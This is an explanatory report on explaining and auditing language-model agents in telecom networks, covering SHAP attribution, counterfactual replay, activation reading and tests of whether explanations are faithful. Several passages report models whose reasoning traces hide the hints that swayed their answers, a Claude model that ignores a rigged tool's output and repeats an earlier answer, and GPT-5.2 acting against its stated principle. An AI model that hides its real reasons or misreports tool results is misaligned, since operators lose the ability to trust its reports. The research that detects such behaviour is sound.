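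Such an agent needs no labelled examples, whereas CRAFT needs a labelled dataset and a new round of training for each task. But that training takes little energy, on average 1.13 kilowatt-hours per model, including writing and checking the traces. This is 59% less than GRPO, though about 14 times as much as training on labels alone. The finished model can run on the company's own hardware, while a large model needs much more computation for every decision.

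A small model trained for a specialised task can be more accurate than a much larger general one. Zhou and colleagues prompted Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and it found the right cause in only 12.6% of cases. *Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks* (2025), which introduced the dataset, reported 33.8% for the same model, so the result depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. A specially trained model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 87.6% in that study. Qwen3-32B is well behind the best models of late 2026, so the gap between large general models and small specialised ones may be smaller now.

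Writing a trace also takes time. According to *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026), models with 30 to 70 billion parameters typically need tens of milliseconds per token. At 20 milliseconds per token, a 200-token trace takes four seconds, but the near-real-time loop has a one-second limit. In *Intent Interpretation at RIC Timescales*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on turning operators' requests into radio policies. Even with reasoning switched off or at its minimum, two commercially hosted language models met the one-second limit on only 17.9% and 0% of calls. A "decision model" met it on 99.8%, but it picks each setting from a list without writing any text, so the operator has no trace to read.

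The delay did not clearly harm phone service in the main simulation, which supports using language models in the slow loop. But long reasoning traces can still create queues. When two requests arrived per second, one in twenty waited over 20 seconds for the slower of the two models.

Small models are faster, and *EdgeReasoning* (2025) found that their response time on compact hardware grows predictably with the length of the output, so a company can limit the reasoning trace to meet a deadline. However, the smallest model in that study, with 1.5 billion parameters, was most accurate with its reasoning suppressed. Gajjar and Shah do not report how long their models take per decision. Since each traffic window covers 16 seconds, a trace that took several seconds would keep up with the data but would be too slow for the near-real-time loop.

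Long traces are also hard to read. Bhambri and colleagues showed four kinds of trace to 100 people, 25 for each kind. Long traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 3.3 out of 5 for helping readers understand why the model reached its answer. Short traces built from fixed rules scored 4.9. Yet models trained on the R1 traces were the most accurate in most of the tests, and those trained on the rule-based traces were the least accurate. The participants judged answers to general questions and rated their own understanding, so an operator might respond differently.

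Summaries of the R1 traces scored 4.5, almost as high as the rule-based ones. A company could show the operator a summary and keep the full trace for investigators, as the Greek system does with tool results. But a second language model wrote these summaries, and it could misstate a reason.

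## Answering "why" and "what if" questions

Language models write reasoning traces and their summaries, so an operator may want reasons that do not depend on the model's own account. Software can calculate how much each input contributed to a prediction, or what would have happened if one input had been different. Researchers have applied the first approach mainly to the conventional models that an agent consults, and the second to agents themselves.

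### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Feature attribution answers a "why" question by giving each input a score. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. In a prediction model, the inputs are the players and the prediction is the winnings. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, a family of methods for calculating or estimating these values. The score of input *i* is

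φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. *n* is the total number of inputs, and *v(S)* is the model's average output given only the inputs in *S*. The second bracket is therefore the change in that average when input *i* is added to *S*. The first bracket weights the groups so that every order of adding the inputs counts equally. The inputs' scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

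Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the software fills the gaps with values from a set of reference cases. The scores then depend on which cases the engineers chose.

Suppose a model estimates the risk that a signal sent along a proposed optical route will arrive with too many errors, and rejects the route if the risk is above 50%. Its only inputs are the length of the route and the modulation order, which is the number of distinct symbols the transmitter can send. A signal with a higher order carries more data but is easier to corrupt. The proposed route is long and the order is high. The table gives invented risks for two models.

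| What the model knows about the route | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| neither input | 10% | 10% |
| length only | 30% | 55% |
| modulation order only | 20% | 45% |
| both | 90% | 90% |

In model A, revealing the length first raises the risk from 10% to 30%, or 20 points. Revealing it second raises the risk from 20% to 90%, or 70 points. The average of these two increases is 45 points, the Shapley value of the length. Revealing the modulation order adds 10 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 35 points. The two values add up to 80 points, the difference between the average risk of 10% and this route's risk of 90%.

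Model B gives the same scores as model A, 45 and 35, but an operator would need to treat it differently. Suppose the operator asks whether the route would pass with a normal modulation order. Subtracting 35 points from 90% leaves a risk of 55%, which suggests that the model would still reject the route. That is correct for model B. In model A, the risk would fall to 30% and the route would pass, because length and modulation order are dangerous mainly in combination. An operator of model A who relied on the scores might waste time looking for a shorter route.

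SHAP can also calculate interaction values, which separate the joint effect of two inputs from their individual effects. For model A, they assign 20 points to the length, 10 to the modulation order and 50 to the combination. For model B, they assign 45, 35 and 0. But there are more numbers to read, since a model with 12 inputs has 66 pairs.

### Turning the scores into sentences

In *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks*, Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2025) used a language model to describe such numbers in words. Their predictor, a conventional model built from decision trees, takes 12 facts about a proposed optical route and predicts the bit error rate, the share of bits that will arrive wrong. SHAP calculates the scores and interactions, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32.8 billion parameters describes them.

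The researchers compared two ways of prompting DeepSeek-R1. The baseline prompt contained only the individual SHAP values and a request to explain them. The new prompt added the interaction values, rules for reading positive and negative scores, an instruction to pick the two or three most important inputs, and a fixed answer format. Two senior researchers who specialise in explainable AI for optical networks judged the explanations for 40 predictions. They worked separately and did not know which prompt had produced which text.

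| Measure | Baseline prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness: the text matches the SHAP output | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Scope: the text covers the most important points | 88.8% | 95.0% |
| Usefulness, out of 5 | 3.77 | 4.38 |

Rezaei and colleagues report these results as improvements of 12.2% in usefulness and 6.2% in scope. The first figure is the gain of 0.61 points as a share of the five-point scale, and the second is a difference in percentage points. The percentages are consistent with 80 ratings, two for each prediction. On that basis, the prompts differ by five ratings on scope and by only one on correctness. The usefulness ratings varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The new prompt probably gives better explanations, but the study cannot show whether the interaction values or the clearer instructions caused the improvement, because the researchers changed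 both at once.

The choice of language model may matter more than either. In an earlier study of the same task, which Rezaei and colleagues cite, ChatGPT 3.5 reached only 65% correctness, even after checking its own answers.

One route had only six spans (stretches of fibre between amplifiers). The span count had a negative score because this low number reduced the predicted error rate. One of the baseline's mistakes was to interpret the score as meaning that adding spans reduces errors. An engineer who followed that explanation would have made the signal worse. The new prompt led to the correct interpretation, and DeepSeek-R1 then generated advice to lower the modulation order from 64 towards 16. That advice is a prediction about a different route, which an engineer can check by running the predictor again with the new value.

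One instruction in the new prompt could also hide faults in the predictor. If an input seems to affect the error rate in a way that contradicts expert knowledge, the prompt instructs DeepSeek-R1 to look for the reason in the interaction values and revise its conclusion. Interactions will sometimes be the true reason, but a strange effect can also mean that the predictor has learned something false, which an engineer would want to find out.

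These explanations cover only the predictor. A correctness of 97.5% means that the text almost always matched the SHAP scores. It does not measure whether the predicted error rate was right or show how DeepSeek-R1 reaches its own decisions. Confusion is most likely when the same language model both explains the scores and runs the network, because readers can easily mistake its fluent explanation of the predictor for an explanation of its own decisions.

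Attribution also takes time. In *XAI-on-RAN*, Basaran and Dressler (2025) measured the delay on a mobile network testbed, using a model that predicts data speeds in about 5 milliseconds. SHAP added an estimated 15 milliseconds, even when limited to 16 samples. With so few samples, its scores changed somewhat from run to run. Integrated gradients, which tracks how the output changes as the inputs move from a neutral starting point to their actual values, added 2.8 milliseconds. Basaran and Dressler recommend SHAP for offline audits, which a company can run later if it stores the inputs.

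In principle, the Shapley formula could also score the inputs of a language-model agent, such as the load reading and the old instruction in the Christmas market example. Software would have to run the agent with every combination of inputs. For 12 retrieved documents, that means 4,096 runs, or about four and a half hours at four seconds per run. A language model can also respond differently to identical inputs, so a change between two runs may not necessarily result from removing a document.

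### What if the operator had worded the request differently?

After a disappointing result, an operator may wonder whether a different request would have worked better. Giving the agent the new request will not answer this, because the traffic, the radio conditions and the model's random choices will have changed. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) propose a way to change only the request and keep the rest of the episode the same.

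They describe the episode with a structural causal model, a set of functions that compute each event from its causes and an element of chance:

A = f_A(X, U_A)

Z = f_Z(A, U_Z)

Y = f_Y(X, A, Z, U_Y)

*X* is the operator's request, *A* the agent's action, *Z* the readings the network returns, and *Y* the agent's report. Each *U* stands for the chance events at one step. To answer a "what if" question, the software replaces *X* with a new request *X′*, keeps all three *U*s the same, and recomputes *A*, *Z* and *Y*.

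The random choices of the language model are easy to keep because software generates them. At each step, the model assigns a probability P(v) to every possible token *v*. The software adds a random number U(v) to the logarithm of each probability and picks the token with the highest total:

next token = the *v* with the largest log P(v) + U(v)

Suppose a vague request leaves the model to choose between two scheduling methods. It gives the first a probability of 60% and the second 40%, and their random numbers are 0.3 and 0.5. Adding each random number to the natural log of the method's probability gives −0.51 + 0.3 = −0.21 and −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42, so the model chooses the first method, which has the higher total. A reworded request changes the probabilities to 50% each. With the same random numbers, the totals are −0.39 and −0.19, so the model chooses the second method. The new wording must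 have caused the switch, since nothing else changed. With fresh random numbers, the choice could have switched even if the wording had stayed the same.

A company can do this only if it has the random numbers. Farzaneh and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, an open model they could run themselves. A company that rents a model over the internet would need the supplier to record the numbers and allow the replay.

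Nobody records the network's chance events, so the software has to estimate them. It uses a simulator, or digital twin, of the network. The researchers ran the simulator many times with known chance events and trained a neural network to infer those events from the action and the readings. For a real episode, the neural network outputs conditions that fit what happened, such as a weak signal for one of the phones.

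The table follows one "what if" question through these steps. The request is based on an example in the paper, and the readings are invented. A proportional fair scheduler favours each phone when its signal is better than usual, while a round-robin scheduler gives every phone a turn regardless of signal.

| Step | What happened | What if? | What the software keeps the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | eight users, 5 Mbit/s each, for 10 seconds, proportional fair scheduler | same, but round-robin scheduler | everything else in the request |
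| Action | settings file with the proportional fair scheduler | settings file with the round-robin scheduler | the model's random numbers |
| Readings | user 3 gets 3 Mbit/s, the others get 5 | user 3 gets 2.5 Mbit/s, the others get 5 | estimated conditions, including user 3's weak signal |
| Report | one user fell short | the same user would have fallen further short | the random numbers for the report |

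The operator learns that round-robin scheduling would have made things slightly worse. If the operator had simply run the new request, user 3 might have had a strong signal this time and reached 5 Mbit/s, making round-robin scheduling look like the solution.

### How well the method worked

Farzaneh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 5G cell. GPT-4 wrote 300 requests and an altered version of each. A detailed simulation stood in for the real network, so they could calculate the true answer by rerunning it with the altered request and the same random seed. A simplified version of the simulation served as the digital twin. They compared their method with two simpler ones that don't try to hold the episode fixed.

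| Method | Error in share of time above 5 Mbit/s | Error in share of time above 15 ms delay | Closest report in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the episode fixed and use the digital twin | 3 points | 5 points | 92 |
| Run the new request on the network again | 14 points | 20 points | 8 |
| Run the new request on the digital twin, with new chance events | 18 points | 26 points | 0 |

The second row is the most informative. Running the new request on the "real" network gave a worse answer than running it on a simplified simulator that kept the original conditions. For a question about one particular evening, knowing that evening's conditions mattered more than having a perfect copy of the network.

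The 92% figure may overstate how often the reports were right, because GPT-4 picked the closest of three and the closest could still have been wrong. The digital twin was also unusually good, since it had the same software and layout as the network it imitated. When the researchers tested four levels of realism, errors were largest with the crudest twin, which ignored obstacles and rapid changes in the signal. If a twin leaves out an important factor, the answer will attribute that factor's effects to the wrong conditions.

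The test requests were simpler than many that operators write. Each alteration changed a stated setting (the scheduler, the number of users, the traffic or the duration), so the agent mainly had to copy the new value into a file. Operators would benefit more from comparing vague wordings, such as "keep video calls usable" and "give video calls priority", where the agent has to interpret the difference. The method should handle such requests in the same way, but these results do not establish how accurately.

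### What the guarantee covers

The software cannot know the original conditions exactly, so Farzaneh and colleagues also let it produce several possible reports, each based on a different estimate. It keeps a report if its quality score is high enough and it is not too similar to those already in the set. It stops when the best report reaches a third threshold. The researchers set these thresholds, together called λ, with a technique known as conformal calibration, which uses past cases where the true answer is known. The guarantee is

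P( R(λ) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

R(λ) is the share of cases in which no report in the set is good enough, and ε is the highest share the company will accept. δ is the risk that the calibration cases were unrepresentative by chance. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the company could be 95% confident that at least nine out of ten sets contain a report that is good enough. If no thresholds meet the target, the method returns nothing.

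The operator gets a set of reports but does not learn which one is good. If the set has three reports and all of them predict that user 3 would have fallen short, the operator can rely on that point. If they disagree, the operator knows that the question has no firm answer. A single confident report would not show this uncertainty, though it would be quicker to read.

Strict guarantees need many calibration cases. Farzaneh and colleagues used 150. Even if none of these had failed, they could only have guaranteed a failure rate of at most about 2% with 95% confidence, because 0.98¹⁵⁰ is just under 0.05. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% would take about 300 cases without a failure, and more if the company tries several sets of thresholds. In some of their additional experiments, they accepted a failure rate of 50%, which is enough to study the method but would be of little use in a control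 room.

This is harder on a real network, because nobody can rerun last Saturday evening with a different request. The company would have to get its "true" answers from a simulator, so the guarantee would apply to the simulator rather than the network. The guarantee also holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases, which is least likely during an unusual failure. And because a language model decided whether a report was good enough, its mistakes carry over to the guarantee.

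### Asking the model what would have changed its decision

Asking the agent directly would take much less work. Suppose the agent moves users off cell A whenever the load exceeds 80%, and it did so at 92%. The operator asks at what load the agent would have left them on the cell. "At 79%" would be correct and precise, "at 5%" would be correct but almost useless, and "at 90%" would be false.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* that language models tend to give the two bad kinds of answer. They gave seven models simple yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting from a person's age and education whether they earned over $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could run them all and find exactly where each model changed its decision. They then asked each model to alter an input so that its own decision would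 change, and checked the answer in a new conversation.

When the researchers set no further condition, the models' alterations usually worked but were far too large. The alterations by OpenAI's o3 changed its decision every time. But when it had to make a house expensive enough to cross a price threshold, it chose the largest house allowed, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest alteration that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of alterations that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest working alteration only 15% of the time.

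The models do not seem to have treated the question as being about their own decisions. The researchers read 30 reasoning traces from one model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, and found that it calculated distances correctly but never tried to predict its own decision. Explicitly telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

Larger models may be better at altering a text so that their own decision changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on film reviews and sentence pairs. Each doubling in model size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the share of alterations that changed the model's decision. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link with ability, but they tested only fairly large models and required the smallest possible change.

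Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to name the key evidence before altering the text. The alterations became smaller and more closely matched the evidence people had marked, but they changed the models' decisions less often. The prompt had made the explanations more plausible but less faithful. A network company that tunes its prompts until engineers like the explanations could get the same result without noticing.

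Models' explanations of their decisions can still help predict their behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations by 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, helped other language models predict what the explaining model would do in a similar case. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of prediction errors. They also helped more than explanations written by a different model that had made the same decision, even when that model was stronger, which suggests that models' explanations draw on some information about themselves that other models lack. But 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the similar case wrong. The cases concerned subjects such as health and employment, and nobody has run the same test on network agents.

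An operator can therefore treat the agent's answer to a "what if" question as a hypothesis and test it with software. If the agent says it would have left the users alone at 90% load, the software changes the load reading to 90%, runs the agent again in a new conversation without access to the live network, and records what it does. The software can also find the load at which the decision changes without relying on the agent's answer. It can locate this threshold to within one percentage point in about seven runs by repeatedly halving the range between 0% and 92%, provided the decision changes only once in that range and chance has little effect on it.

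### Reading the model's activations

Rerunning an agent reveals which inputs matter but not how the model used them. Some researchers therefore try to read the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, translate activations into English (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy of the model describes an activation in a few lines of text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation between activations.

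In one of their cases, the researchers rigged a tool, and Claude ignored its output and repeated an answer it had worked out earlier. The descriptions of the activations indicated that it was using the earlier answer, and a separate method that traces the model's computation confirmed this. An operator would worry about a similar case, in which a network agent calls a tool to measure the load on cell A and then reports the load it had expected. Software could detect the mismatch by comparing the report with the tool's logged output, but it could not determine where the reported number had come from.

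The descriptions can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that they sometimes include details that were not in the text the model was reading. These errors are easy to spot, but false claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes rather than individual statements, and confirm their findings by other means. The method also produces hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so running it over every token of a long transcript would take too much compute.

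A more basic objection, raised in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), is that a successful reconstruction proves that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does. In the market example, the words "Christmas market, cell B, earlier instruction" might be enough to rebuild the activation, whether or not the instruction influenced the decision. To find out, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the decision changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in a few cases. They edited a description and fed the difference back into the model, which then ended a rhyme with a different word about half the time.

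An operator might prefer to ask questions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer any question in plain language about another model's activations, such as which instruction that model is following. However, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

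Simpler methods give narrower answers. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a web-browsing agent that often tried to click on things that did not exist. About a third of its 2,071 actions were invented like this. A simple classifier could often predict an invented action from the activations before the agent wrote anything, scoring 0.80 where chance is 0.5. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction corrected 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones.

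This did not amount to an explanation. The researchers could not find a small part of the model that was responsible, and adjusting the most promising parts corrected at most 8.9% of the errors. They established that the list of available actions influenced the errors, but not which features of a list caused them. The correction also became much less effective after a small change in how the prompt presented the actions. A network company that reworded its agent's instructions would therefore have to retest such a tool.

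Conventional software handles this particular error better, because it can reject any action that is not on the list. Activations could be more useful for decisions that pass every check, such as moving users to cell B for the wrong reason. Nobody has yet shown that activations can expose such a false reason in a network agent. A company also needs access to the model's internal values, which suppliers of commercial models do not normally give customers. For now, these methods are more useful to a supplier auditing a model before release, or to engineers investigating an incident on a model they run themselves, than to an operator deciding whether to approve a change.

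## Testing whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour

A network company that cannot read an agent's activations can still test the agent's stated reasons by changing its input and rerunning it away from the live network. Researchers have run such tests almost entirely on general language models that answer questions or classify cases in other fields. Their results indicate what can go wrong in a network agent, but not how often.

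### Removing the evidence an explanation cites

Suppose an agent moves users to cell B and cites the load reading from cell A. The tester deletes that reading, leaves everything else as it was, and runs the agent again. The deletion score, which researchers call comprehensiveness, is

D = p(*y* | *x*) − p(*y* | *x* without *E*)

Here *x* is the full input, *E* is the evidence the explanation cites, and p is the probability that the agent makes its original decision *y*. If the agent moves the users in 28 of 30 runs with the reading and in 4 of 30 without it, the score is 0.93 − 0.13 = 0.80. A score near zero means the agent was about as likely to make the same decision without the evidence it cited.

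*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) applies this test to models that flag unsafe prompts and quote the passages that led them to do so. Deleting all the quoted passages lowered the probability of an "unsafe" verdict by 0.44 to 0.81, depending on the data. Some of that drop is expected, because a prompt without its dangerous passages is safer. The researchers also deleted one, two and three passages at a time, which helps when evidence overlaps. If a load reading and a congestion alarm both indicate that cell A is full, deleting only one may change nothing, even though the agent used both.

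Deleting the cited evidence can show that a stated reason had no influence, but it cannot reveal influences that the explanation left out. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls the first fault unsoundness and the second incompleteness. To find omissions, the tester keeps the cited evidence and deletes the rest. In the Christmas market example, the tester would keep the load reading and delete the old instruction. If the agent then left the users on cell A, the load reading could not have been the whole reason.

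Luo and colleagues also use this deletion to repair unfaithful explanations. They give the model only the facts it said it used and ask again, so that nothing else can influence the new answer. This made explanations more faithful on two datasets. Doing the same on a network would be dangerous, because an agent that left a hospital out of its explanation would then make its new decision without any information about the hospital.

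In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's reasoning trace reflects the articles that influence its forecasts of news events. They removed one retrieved article at a time, in 1,303 trials, and averaged the model's stated probability over three runs. The forecast moved by more than five percentage points in 460 trials. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning trace changed no more than it does between repeated runs on the same input. The true share could be higher or lower, because some of the shifts were probably chance, given only three runs, and a measure of overall text similarity can miss one changed sentence in a long trace.

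These tests are easier if the agent states its reasons in a form that software can check. In *Keep Your Receipts* (2026), an agent that builds a database of facts lists the sets of evidence on which each entry depends. Each list implies what will happen if some of that evidence is removed, and running the agent again without it tests that prediction. Asking a second model whether the evidence supports the entry would not test this, because evidence can support an entry even if the agent didn't need it.

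### Changing the factor the agent calls decisive

An agent might stop simply because a reading is missing, so the tester can replace the value instead of removing it. If the agent calls a load of 92% decisive, setting it to 40% should change the decision. If the agent says that the time of day made no difference, changing the time should have no effect. The tester has to choose the new values because models are poor at finding the smallest change that would alter their own decisions. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat this as a matter of consistency between a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour, and argue that developers should train models for it as well as test for it.

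The explanation should change along with the decision. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) built a system that recommends whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate money-laundering alerts. They altered a key fact and checked whether the recommendation changed as expected and whether the rationale stopped citing evidence that was no longer there. On synthetic data, the system scored 0.98 for valid citations but only 0.76 for faithfulness, which measured how coherently it responded to these changes.

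In both cases, the tester already knows which factor to change. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for causes that nobody had planted. They ran models 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users' conversations. A stronger model flagged unexpected behaviour, proposed causes, and tested each one by editing the prompt and collecting new responses. In 26 of 30 responses to one prompt, the model Gemma misdescribed what a piece of code did. When the stronger model renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The names had misled Gemma, although they had no effect on what the code did.

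An investigation of this kind costs about one to two dollars. A network company could use the same method after an agent did something odd, if the company had kept the full input.

### Planting a hint

Another test adds a known influence to the prompt. The tester asks each question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and selects the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The disclosure rate is the share of those cases in which the reasoning trace includes a statement that the hint influenced the answer.

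*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known version of this test, which added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed using the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Training the models to answer correctly raised these rates slightly at first, but they then levelled off.

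Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions and similar hints. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models disclosed this in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier rate. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of disclosure. A disclosure rate therefore applies to one model under one set of hints, and customers can learn little from it unless the supplier also describes the test set-up.

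The table gives the rates for each kind of hint under two ways of judging the traces. One method used Claude Sonnet 4, and the other searched for keywords and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three models. The network examples are invented.

| Hint | Similar influence on a network agent | Claude as judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | a past decision in the agent's memory | 35.5% | 68.6% |
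| An expert's opinion | a senior engineer's guess in a ticket | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | a recommended value in a file header | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that grading software expects | a target that a dashboard rewards | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from unauthorised access | text copied from a restricted system | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Much of the gap between the columns probably arises because a trace can mention a hint without admitting its influence. A trace passes a keyword search if it mentions the professor's opinion, even if it then says the problem was worked out independently and gives the professor's answer. Claude applied a stricter test, judging whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Under that test, the rate is lowest for the model's own supposed earlier answer, the hint most like the old instruction in the Christmas market example.

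Young also compared the traces with the final answers. A rough keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint in 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The models were prompted to select one option, so there was little reason to discuss hints in the final answers. Even so, a company that shows operators only the agent's closing report should test that report as well as the trace.

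Hint tests have two weaknesses. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that omitting the hint does not by itself make a trace unfaithful. The tests also produce data only when a model follows the hint, so they yield fewer cases as models become harder to mislead. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

### Predicting the next decision

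Mayne and colleagues therefore score an explanation by how much it helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a similar question. The second model predicts once without the explanation and once with it:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises prediction accuracy from 70% to 79% removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of questions, such as questions about two patients whose records differed in one or two features. Their gains of 11% to 37% correspond to only 4 to 11 more correct predictions per hundred.

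When the researchers substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from a little over 30%. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a sensible explanation of the answer, not from the model's knowledge of itself.

People may benefit less from explanations than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, and their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Accuracy rose by six points when the researchers altered the questions by adding context, but fell by two when GPT-3.5 wrote the new questions.

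To test methods that read a model's activations, Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change the target model's behaviour. Natural language autoencoders, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions. An operator who wants to know why a model behaved as it did needs a description that links cause and effect. The natural language autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them in this way for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

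### How the results can be both bad and good

A model's explanations can help people predict its behaviour even if they leave out most of the hints that influenced it. Suppose an agent moves users on 100 busy evenings, on 95 because of the load and on 5 because of an old instruction, but always gives the load as its reason. A colleague who believes these explanations will predict the agent correctly on most evenings, so the explanations score well on prediction. But the disclosure rate is zero on the five evenings when the instruction mattered.

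Sarfati and colleagues found a similar contrast within a single model. When they removed real articles, the trace stayed the same in 23% of the cases that mattered. When they inserted one misleading article, it influenced the model on most questions, but this influence was concealed on only 2.9% of them. The two rates have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable. Still, a model may readily cite a striking new article but omit the routine evidence it also relied on.

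An operator needs prediction scores to judge whether the agent's explanations are worth reading on an ordinary shift, and disclosure rates to judge whether those explanations can reveal an influence that should not be there. Mayne and colleagues warn that their prediction score is an average and may not give enough assurance where the worst case matters. In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, contrary to its stated principle.

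### Training models to give better reasons

Developers can train models on these tests. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, run a model on a question with a hint and again without it. A second model reads the question with the hint, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts what the first model answered without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning until the prediction is right, up to ten times. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely. CRAFT's filter also uses a second reader to recover an answer, but it doesn't change the input.

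Hase and Potts score the result as

G = √(share of real influences detected × share of non-influences correctly cleared)

A model that always attributes its answer to the hint scores zero, as does one that never mentions the hint. Training raised this score by 35 points for GPT-OSS-120B on questions with hints. On more general changes to the questions, measured by plain accuracy, the gain was 2 points. The improvement did not carry over to hints that argue against an answer. An agent trained this way might report that an old instruction led it to move users, but not that a note in a ticket discouraged it from adding capacity.

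Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a wider range of cases to predict whether a specific edit would change their behaviour. The models improved on new investigations and on hints, which the training had not targeted. A company can find out whether an edit changes the behaviour by making it, so the practical aim is better explanations. When the researchers trained models to write open-ended explanations, these helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often false.

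### A test for an agent that reprioritises traffic

No published study appears to test whether an agent that runs a telecom network or power grid explains its behaviour faithfully. *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN* defines an explanation as a causal reasoning trace that links network events to the conditions that triggered them. To test that causal link, engineers would have to alter the logs and rerun the agent. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) evaluates agents that each control one router, but checks the resulting network and the evidence for it, not the agents' reasons.

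The following design is illustrative, and all its results are invented. The agent decides whether video calls get priority over downloads in a crowded cell. With each decision, it must name the decisive factors from a fixed list: the load on the cell, the delay on video calls, a hospital in the area, a traffic forecast, and stored instructions.

1. Engineers take past situations from many sites and dates, and the agent decides and explains each one.
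2. They change one factor to a clearly different value that occurs in the company's records, such as a load of 40% in place of 92%.
3. They run the agent 30 times on the original situation and 30 times on the altered one.
4. Software classes the change as influential if it moves the share of runs with the original decision by at least 50 percentage points, and as not influential if it moves it by at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues use the same limits. Changes in between go on a separate list, and the company reports how many there were.
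5. The engineers continue until they have 30 influential and 30 non-influential changes for each factor, or 300 cases in total.

The explanation passes a case if it named a factor that proved influential or left out a factor that did not. The test takes 18,000 runs, or 20 hours at four seconds per run.

The engineers need equal numbers of cases where stored instructions mattered and cases where they did not. Otherwise, an agent could score well by never mentioning the instructions. If they mattered in only 3 of 60 cases, such an agent would pass 95% of the cases but fail all 3 where the instructions had an influence. Because the two kinds of case are balanced, the overall score does not estimate how often explanations are right in daily use.

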